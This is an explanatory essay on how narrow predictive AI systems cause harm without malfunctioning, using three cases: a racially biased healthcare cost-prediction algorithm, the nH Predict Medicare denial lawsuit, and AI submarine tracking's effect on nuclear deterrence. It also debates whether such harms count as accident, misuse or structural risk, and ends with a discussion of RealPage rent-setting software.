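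The software takes one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicts their total medical spending in the following year. Race is not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. Those who scored above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

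Outsiders seldom see how commercial software of this kind works. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label (the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict) and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to Y when

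E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with equal scores should have the same average outcome. The researchers tested this first with cost as the outcome and then with health.

The software predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the software predicted health badly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. A count of conditions is itself a proxy for health, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol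 and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The two results fit together because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. The paper suggests that Black patients may miss appointments because of transport, jobs or childcare, may distrust doctors, or may face discrimination from them.

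Two imaginary patients, Ms Green and Ms Hill, have the same four chronic illnesses and the same need for a nurse's help. Green sees a specialist whenever she should, and her care costs $3,000 per illness, or $12,000 a year. Hill has no car and can't easily leave work, so she misses appointments, and her care costs $2,000 per illness, or $8,000 a year. The model predicts the same totals for next year. If the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, Green gets a place and Hill doesn't. Hill would need six illnesses to qualify. A year later both bills match the predictions exactly, so the model has made no error if it is judged only on predicting cost.

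### Changing the label

To see how much the gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not achieve this simply by buying better software, because the simulation used records of how ill people turned out to be, which nobody has when the hospital makes its choice.

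A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three models, again without race, and changed only the label. They then used each model to score patients whose records were not used in training, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
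|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Even a hospital that cared mainly about money could have chosen the label in the middle row, because care-management programmes save money by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on some other things, such as primary care.

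The doctors who reviewed cases mostly followed the ranking they were given and did little to correct its bias against Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had drawn names at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

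After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

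### Where the unintended behaviour lay

The case is hard to call an accident, because the predictor was supposed to predict spending and did so well. A more accurate cost model would presumably have reproduced the inequality in spending more faithfully. The unintended behaviour appears only when a hospital, relying on the predictions, gives places to healthier people ahead of sicker ones, so it involves both the hospital and the software.

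Safety engineers have no trouble calling this an accident. As *Unsafe at any AUC* explains, they hold that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification, because the harm comes from how the components fit together. The paper uses the cost predictor as an example of poor risk perception: the developers worried explicitly about bias but failed to see that their proxy concealed it. (The AUC in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy.)

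Whether the result was unintended also depends on whose intentions count. Predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money, and it was also normal. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients got the result it intended. But the stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and by that standard the selection went wrong. The manufacturer's response suggests that it agreed.

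### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

The second predictor concerns Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Many of them choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private company runs for a set payment per member. If a member needs weeks in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, the company decides how long to pay, and it has a financial interest in a short stay.

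UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a program that estimates the length of such stays. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days. This estimate could help a family and a nursing home plan, but it can't show when a particular person is fit to go home, because some similar patients will have needed much longer than average.

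Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, based on the algorithm's estimate. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. They want to represent a class that could include thousands of patients in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, a trade report from that month.

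In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that the company knew both facts. Many headlines have turned the first figure into a "90% error rate". Out of 1,000 denials, the alleged figures would mean two appeals and about two reversals, leaving 998 denials that nobody re-examined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but the figures don't show that the other 998 denials were correct.

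A more serious allegation concerns the company's management of its staff. Citing reporting by the health news outlet STAT, Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average instead, ten extra days for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. Either way, the rule would turn an estimate into something close to a limit. It would also make the software look better than it was, because any stay that ended on the predicted day would be recorded as a successful prediction.

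UnitedHealth denies the central claim, that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse coverage. Its lawyers write in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) that they have repeatedly told the plaintiffs this. They have also argued that requests for evidence about the program's developers rest on a "faulty premise", because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company also maintains in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that federal Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals and that they sued the wrong party.

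The main evidence from outside the lawsuit is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after hospital stays. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but the increase doesn't establish that the refusals were wrong or that the software caused the increase. naviHealth also brought its own employees and procedures, and care after hospital stays includes rehabilitation hospitals, where the company has given evidence that it does not use nH Predict.

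The court has not ruled on whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether the company kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

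In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care. The order also covers pay, evaluation and discipline records for the staff who recommend how long care should last, but not the source code or the underlying data. By August neither side had questioned a witness under oath about the facts. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of the whole class and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

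Potter reports that Humana, another large insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar suit, while Cigna is defending one over a different system. Shared incentives may well have contributed. But if the allegation about the 1% target is true, UnitedHealth could have dropped that target on its own, so the harm would not be structural in the strict sense.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

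In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that neither word fits what he considers the most likely kind of AI disaster, in which nobody takes an obvious risk seriously enough. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, but his argument applies to smaller harms. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to others for a large benefit to themselves. Calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who "should have known better", while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that someone wanted it to happen. He later clarified that he mainly objects to treating the two words as the only options.

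Several researchers disagreed in the comments. John Wentworth said he associates "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Steven Byrnes added that people get blamed for accidents all the time. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, people naturally say he hit it by accident, but nobody thinks he is innocent. President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also assigned plenty of blame.

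Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's paper on four areas of risk, wrote that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

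Rob Bensinger defended the underlying distinction, which he took to be between harms that developers intended and harms they didn't. His main objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor. He disliked a commenter's suggestion to replace it with "recklessness", because researchers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that there was no problem. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that developers sought the outcome or only that they knew it would follow. In another reply, he wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

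Krueger's question matters more than the dispute over connotations. Byrnes wanted to use "accident" for any bad outcome that came from an AI system doing things its designers never wanted, even if they had been reckless. The cost predictor doesn't fit that definition, because it did what its designers wanted and the harm came from what they had asked for. A side effect that the responsible party expected but did not seek is even harder to classify as either accident or misuse. Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are poor categories for the largest risks, and gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems follow orders and everyone dies in the crossfire.

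### A legal scale from accident to intent

A slide in Krueger's post, adapted from Henry Ashton, replaces the two words with five legal degrees of culpability. The table gives each one's rough meaning in criminal law and applies it to an imaginary insurer with a program that predicts how long patients will need care.

| Degree | Rough meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm | The program underestimates stays for a rare complication that nobody had reason to check |
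| Negligence | The responsible party did not foresee the harm but should have | Managers never compare the predictions with the results of appeals |
| Recklessness | The responsible party knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Managers learn that most appeals succeed and still make staff follow the predictions |
| Oblique intent | The responsible party did not seek the harm but knew it was virtually certain | Managers know the rule will deprive patients of care they are entitled to, and keep it for the savings |
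| Intent | The responsible party sought the harm | Managers set the rule in order to refuse care that the company owes |

The program could be identical in all five rows. In the drug-design case, misuse required someone to change the target, but this insurer moves from accident towards misuse by keeping the same target after learning its effects. Recklessness probably counts as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad wording, but Anderljung and Hazell's definition would require at least oblique intent, and perhaps what the last row describes.

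The cost predictor belongs near the innocent end, at least before 2019, though negligence seems a slightly better description than pure accident. As Obermeyer and colleagues note, researchers had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients with the same needs. A manufacturer whose product ranked people by spending could have thought of this and checked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. A defender could still say that the whole industry predicted cost and that the usual accuracy tests revealed nothing wrong.

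After the manufacturer had confirmed the results, it would have been reckless or worse to keep selling the cost score for finding the sickest patients with no warning and no plan to change it. Instead the company worked on a new label. The 2019 paper says the aim was to include the improvements in a later version, but that doesn't prove every hospital received them. Wang and colleagues still listed ImpactPro as predicting cost in 2023, but they relied on the 2019 study, so their listing doesn't show whether hospitals had received the improvements.

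Nobody can place nH Predict on the scale yet. If UnitedHealth's account is right and doctors made each decision with the estimate as background, the tool may not belong on the scale at all, and any wrong denials would be the doctors' mistakes. If managers knew how often appeals succeeded and still disciplined staff for departing from the predictions, they were at least reckless. Their conduct might amount to oblique intent, because a rule that covers thousands of people makes some harms almost certain. Suppose each patient independently has a 1% chance of wrongly losing care. Among 1,000 patients, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

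That argument is incomplete, since by the same reasoning every large hospital intends its surgical deaths. The cases presumably differ in whether the organisation had a good reason to take the risk and whether it tried to reduce it. A trial may not answer those questions about UnitedHealth, because a company can break a contract without knowing it. The claim about good faith, however, may require the court to look at motives.

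The commenters were right that an accident can be somebody's fault. Krueger was right that choosing between accident and misuse hides the middle of the scale, where both health-care cases seem to fall, if they fall anywhere on it. His preferred emphasis on structure fits them less well. Unequal access to care and an industry-wide habit contributed to the first case, but stressing them would draw attention away from the manufacturer, which had the power to change the label and did so.

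### Whether the harm is built in

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues argue that developers cannot repair such tools one at a time, because the harm comes from the practice itself. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Google Maps doesn't qualify because it predicts journey times rather than outcomes for individuals. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight important ones, including ImpactPro and software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

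They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target never quite matches what people care about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool is used on.
- Individual lives are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that no technical fix can remove.
- Proper explanations and appeals cost so much that they cancel the savings from automation.
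- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The paper reports at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. For ImpactPro, the evidence for five of the seven objections is partial or circumstantial, such as a study of a similar tool or the paper's own analysis. The claim that the problems are "built in" is therefore partly a prediction about what closer study would find.

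The cost predictor is evidence against Wang and colleagues' argument in one respect. Its mismatch between cost and need is an example of their second objection, but changing the label removed 84% of the resulting bias by the manufacturer's own measure. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases of this kind are fixable. Wang and colleagues can fairly reply that some mismatch always remains, since no single number captures health. But a small mismatch has very different consequences for patients than a large one, and their argument holds only if the harm is still serious after a competent repair.

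Their first objection is stronger here. A care programme should choose the people it would help most, and neither cost nor illness measures that. One very sick patient might gain a great deal from a nurse's visits, while another might gain little because they already have excellent care. To find out who benefits, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, which takes time and money.

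Some economists think that many decisions need only a prediction. Their standard example is whether to carry an umbrella, since carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the cost study, had earlier helped make this argument. Wang and three colleagues say they found no real case so simple. All four have since joined a much larger group to write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which treats the gap between prediction and intervention as something to bridge.

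The objection about appeals is the most relevant to nH Predict. If the alleged 0.2% is correct, almost nobody used the procedure that was supposed to catch errors, and a procedure that caught most of them would have reduced the savings. In UnitedHealth's favour, Wang and colleagues accept that their criticism is weaker when a person treats the score as one factor among several, which is roughly how the company describes its practice. Whether nH Predict is a clear case of predictive optimization therefore depends on whether the company did use the score that way, which is also disputed in the lawsuit.

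A fair test must also compare the predictors with the alternatives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be biased and erratic, and the doctors in the cost study barely improved on the ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest using simple published rules, increasing the supply of whatever is scarce, or holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would have given Ms Green and Ms Hill equal chances of a place, but it would be a poor way to decide when a 91-year-old should leave a nursing home.

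The evidence supports a weaker claim than the title of Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). These flaws are common enough that developers should expect them, and some, such as a bad label, are easy to fix once somebody looks for them. Wang and colleagues originally called the practice "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a tool is harmless before using it. In the abstract of the published version, they write that the practice fails "on its own terms". Shifting the burden of proof to developers makes sense even on the weaker claim. It would also make it harder for a company to use "accident" as a defence, because a company that had to look for these flaws before launch could hardly say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen them.

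## Tracking submarines and the stability of nuclear deterrence

In the two health-care cases, a single company chose the target and could have chosen a different one, but harm from submarine tracking would be harder to blame on anyone. A program that predicts where submarines are could help start a nuclear war even if it works as its makers intended and every navy that uses it wants only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this as their leading example of how AI could create structural risk.

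Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, either superpower could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. This retaliation, called a second strike, deters an attack only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive a first strike, so nuclear powers put some of their weapons where an enemy can't easily reach them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the main methods in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks called mobile launchers, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

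Missile submarines are generally the hardest of these to find. One boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who destroys all but one has gained very little. But the logic holds only while the boats stay hidden, as Williams (2020) points out in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*

### How software could find a submarine

Radar barely penetrates seawater, but low-frequency sound travels a long way through it. Navies therefore search for submarines mainly with passive sonar, which picks up the noise of their machinery and propellers. A program estimates how likely each stretch of sound is to include a submarine's noise. The program is a narrow optimizer for correct predictions, and a crew decides how to respond to them.

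Detecting submarines by sound is difficult because nearly all the sound a search picks up comes from water with no submarine in it, a problem Tom Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). A search involves thousands or millions of tests an hour. If a program runs a million tests an hour and wrongly flags one in 10,000, its crew gets 100 false alarms every hour. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the quiet boats.

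Combining several kinds of sensor could make submarines easier to find. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake that a radar satellite can detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a submarine being in one patch of sea are 1 to 10,000. A suspicious sound is 50 times as likely with a submarine there as without one, a magnetic distortion 20 times as likely and an apparent wake 10 times as likely. If all three are detected and the sensors err independently, the odds rise to 50 × 20 × 10 ÷ 10,000, or 1 to 1, which is high enough to justify sending an aircraft to investigate. The sound alone would have raised them only to 1 to 200. The hope is that AI models could quickly combine readings from thousands of sensors and detect patterns that human analysts miss.

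### From better detection to a crisis

Avaria and Borland are hypothetical rival nuclear powers. Avaria buys better sonar software to protect its merchant ships, and the software also finds Borland's missile submarines more often. Borland's admirals learn of this, or merely suspect it, and warn their government that a surprise attack might leave Borland unable to retaliate.

In peacetime, Borland has time to build quieter boats or more of them, but in a crisis it has only days. It can send every boat to sea and scatter its mobile launchers, but Avaria will see this and may take it for preparation to attack. Borland can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. That leaves very little time to discover that a report is false. Its last option is to strike first while it still has the weapons. Avaria knows that Borland is under this pressure,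 so it also has a reason to act sooner.

In this scenario, the sonar software never malfunctions and neither government wants a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that the pressure affects even states with defensive motives, and that the fighting need not involve any AI. They write that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the scenario is.

The Cold War offers some reassurance. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union did not respond with a nuclear attack. Its navy came to keep missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that ships, aircraft and other submarines could defend. A country that fears for its deterrent can evidently adapt, slowly and expensively, instead of going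 to war. But the Soviet Union never faced the worst case, because the United States could never find all of its submarines at once.

### Four boats at sea

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and its rival finds each with probability p and destroys any it finds. If the four searches are independent, the rival destroys all four with probability p⁴, and at least one survives with probability 1 − p⁴.

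| Chance of finding each boat | Chance of finding all four | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

A moderate improvement in a weak tracking system has little effect on whether any submarines survive. Doubling p from 25% to 50% reduces the chance that at least one survives only from 99.6% to 94%, whereas raising it from 50% to 90% reduces that chance to about a third. To be 99% sure of destroying all four, the attacker would need to find each with a probability of about 99.7%. Even 99% may not be enough, since *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a low probability of one weapon surviving could still deter an attack.

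Assuming independence favours the defender, however, because the four boats probably share a design and the same model may be used to detect all of them. If the model learns to recognise a sound that every boat of that class makes, it may find them all. In the extreme case where the boats are either all found or all missed, the chance that any survive is 1 − p, which is 50% instead of 94% in the first row and 10% instead of 34% in the second. Shared causes can also help the defender, as when a new decoy works against the model everywhere it is used.

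The calculation also leaves out the time a search takes. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five Russian or Chinese missile boats in bastions of 3 million square kilometres. He makes the search easy by assuming that the Americans know each boat's patrol area, detect everything within 10 kilometres, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the boats stayed still, a complete sweep would take 63 days. Because they move, the chance of detecting all five is only about 10% within 60 days and 77% within 180.

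In a random search, the chance of finding a given boat by time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time for a complete sweep. Given the figures above, software that doubled the detection range would halve T and raise the chance of finding all five boats within 60 days from about 10% to about 45%. The hunters would still have to keep track of each boat until they had found the last one.

Neither side knows p with any confidence. The navy doing the tracking keeps its results secret, and a cautious rival may assume the worst. If p is 30%, the chance that at least one of four boats survives is above 99%. But if their owner believes that p is 90%, it will estimate that chance at only 34%, and may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert because of a capability that its rival doesn't have. Stefanick notes that a state must be confident that its boats can survive and must also convince its adversary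 that they can. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

The same uncertainty ought to restrain an attacker. Lalwani asked whether a US president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine at once to test whether such a system works. But the defender can't be sure that this uncertainty will restrain its rival.

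### Whether AI is making the sea transparent

Most recent technical evidence suggests that new detection technology, including AI, has not made missile submarines much easier to find so far. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, although a summary of the study limits this conclusion to fleets that are "currently survivable". It is therefore less reassuring for countries whose submarines are already easy to track.

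Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for several reasons. Published detection models still perform worse when a sound is faint compared with the background, as it is with a quiet submarine. AI may also help the side that is hiding. A navy can continuously record the waters near its own coast and train models on the recordings to detect intruders, while a distant enemy has far less data. Decoys can be as simple as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker.

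Underwater drones don't easily solve the problem, because radio is of little use underwater and a loud acoustic signal gives them away. Stefanick estimates that drones able to communicate over 10 kilometres would have to be spaced that far apart on a grid to hand over tracking of a submarine from one to the next. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, also cites "basic problems of physics" in communicating with such drones. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physical limits keep the seas far from transparent for now. The sea may also be getting harder to search, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming reduces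 the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it modelled.

David Stupples, a professor of electrical and electronic engineering, expects that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how this might happen. Many radar satellites would look for wakes, other satellites would use lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The lasers need clear weather, though, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

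Pimpale's argument about cost is harder to answer. He expects AI to do much of the engineering work behind satellites and drones, cutting the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then afford a surveillance system that is extremely expensive today, and its rival could not build countermeasures fast enough. In a paper on international security, researchers at OpenAI imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. At that rate, the 20 years of progress in Stefanick's forecast would take two. But this danger comes from general-purpose AI that speeds up research, not from a narrow program that interprets sonar.

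The sceptics have the better case about current tools, but their forecasts for the 2040s deserve less confidence because they seem to assume a fairly ordinary pace of research. Faster research could make sensors much cheaper, though it would not change how sound travels in water. It would also improve decoys and quiet propellers, so the outcome would depend on whether one side had a large lead. Both the sceptics and their critics rely on public evidence, and navies keep their best detection results secret.

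### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, and existing AI is well suited to finding them. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so a developer could use the many photographs of them to train a model to recognise them. The model would only need to narrow the search to an area small enough for an attacker to destroy with nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes satellites that combine radar, which works at night and through cloud, with detailed photographs and AI to watch the ground almost constantly.

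The countermeasures are cheap, though. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars have vastly underestimated how hard the trucks are to track because they assume the owners will operate them badly. An attacker would also have to find every truck and submarine within minutes or hours.

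### Who could remove the pressure

Among narrow tools, submarine tracking is probably the strongest case for the structural label. If an engineer refused to work on sonar software, the company would hire another, and if the company gave up, navies would buy from a competitor. Many governments want the technology. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes a planned Chinese network with sensors from the seabed to space and an AI layer that combines their data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". The network is still in development, and he doubts that it will make the ocean transparent, but he also says that the US military is right to seek the same thing. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar in a large Pacific exercise. *Fluid Foundations* finds that non-military needs such as climate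 science also increasingly drive advances in ocean sensing.

The label "structural risk" fits less well if the agent is the US government. Stefanick considers American attack submarines the most potent threat to Russian and Chinese missile boats, and American missile boats "essentially invulnerable". If he is right, the pressure is very uneven, and the United States could relieve much of it alone by keeping its attack submarines out of the bastions. So the risk meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for engineers, suppliers and most buyers, but perhaps not for the US Navy.

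### When the danger is the purpose

One objection to calling this risk structural is that some states buy tracking tools precisely to threaten a rival's deterrent. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the United States openly planned to attack Soviet missile submarines in their bastions during a war, even a conventional one. It no longer emphasises this in public, but Stefanick quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the navy must "hold at risk" every enemy missile submarine on patrol. Russia or China would see software bought for that purpose as clear misuse.

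The usual reply is that many buyers have other aims. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) describes Britain's £90 million investment in AI, sensors and underwater drones, which has an obvious defensive use. States also watch rival submarines for signs of an impending first strike, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*. Even the officer who wanted to hold Chinese boats at risk had the defensive aim of sinking them if they tried to launch. But a navy able to do that could also sink them before they tried.

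This reply is only partly right. Defensive buyers are enough to sustain the pressure, because sonar that protects a convoy from attack submarines can also find missile submarines, and a rival can't verify the buyer's motives. But a government that acquires the tool to make a disarming strike possible intends the danger, even if it would rather win concessions than fight. Using the tool for such a strike would be misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition. Google DeepMind's definition would exclude it, because the developer built the software for that customer and purpose. Calling the risk structural therefore explains why the danger persists, but some of the governments that add to it are still to blame.

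The two descriptions also suggest different remedies. One is to keep the tool from bad users through export controls, though the Center for Maritime Strategy doubts these would stop the technology from spreading. The other, a structural remedy, is to limit what all sides do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers restricted their own missile defences. Pimpale suggests similar limits on satellites and interceptors but sees little reason for a country with a large lead to accept them. Limits on where attack submarines go might be easier to agree on, but a navy that stayed out of China's bastions to protect nuclear stability would also leave China's ordinary attack submarines safer there.

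## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms

Navies that buy tracking software act separately, and the danger comes from their combined choices. Landlords who buy pricing software might also be acting separately, or they might in effect be running a cartel through a shared program. Tenants overpay in both cases, but the culprits are obvious only if the landlords are running a cartel.

### What RealPage's software did

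RealPage is the largest provider of commercial rent-setting software for ordinary American apartment buildings. Two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), recommend a rent for each floor plan in a building. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed when it settled with the company, explains how they worked.

Both products took data from the software that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The data covered rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. Most of this is confidential. Advertised rents are public, but a rival can't normally find out what a tenant agreed to pay. In AIRM, one trained model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew. The program combined these predictions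 with other information to estimate supply and demand at the building, and recommended a price. RealPage used competing landlords' private data both to train the models and to calculate each day's recommendations.

Rules called "guardrails" could override the result. According to the government's complaint, the program would not recommend a rent below a minimum derived from competitors' data, but it could exceed a maximum derived the same way. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

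Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, reviewed them daily, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the company. An auto-accept feature could also apply them without review. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, but RealPage has put the share well below that.

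### Two landlords across a street

A small example shows why it matters whether one program advises competing landlords. Two landlords own similar buildings on the same street and have no costs. Each can let 10 − 2p + q apartments, where p is its own rent and q is its rival's. A landlord that raises its rent by 1 loses two tenants, one of whom moves to the rival's building.

A landlord maximising only its own income, p(10 − 2p + q), would charge (10 + q)/4, where p is its own rent and q is the other landlord's. Both landlords must charge 10/3, or about 3.33, for neither to gain by changing its rent alone. If a single manager ran both buildings and charged the same rent p in each, each building would let 10 − p apartments, and a rent of 5 would maximise their combined income.

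| | First landlord's rent | Second landlord's rent | First landlord's profit | Second landlord's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each optimizes separately | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| They optimize jointly | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| The first undercuts the joint rent | 3.75 | 5 | 28.1 | 18.8 |

Undercutting between landlords normally protects tenants. If two landlords agreed to charge a rent of 5, each would be tempted to drop to 3.75, and each would have trouble finding out whether the other had done so.

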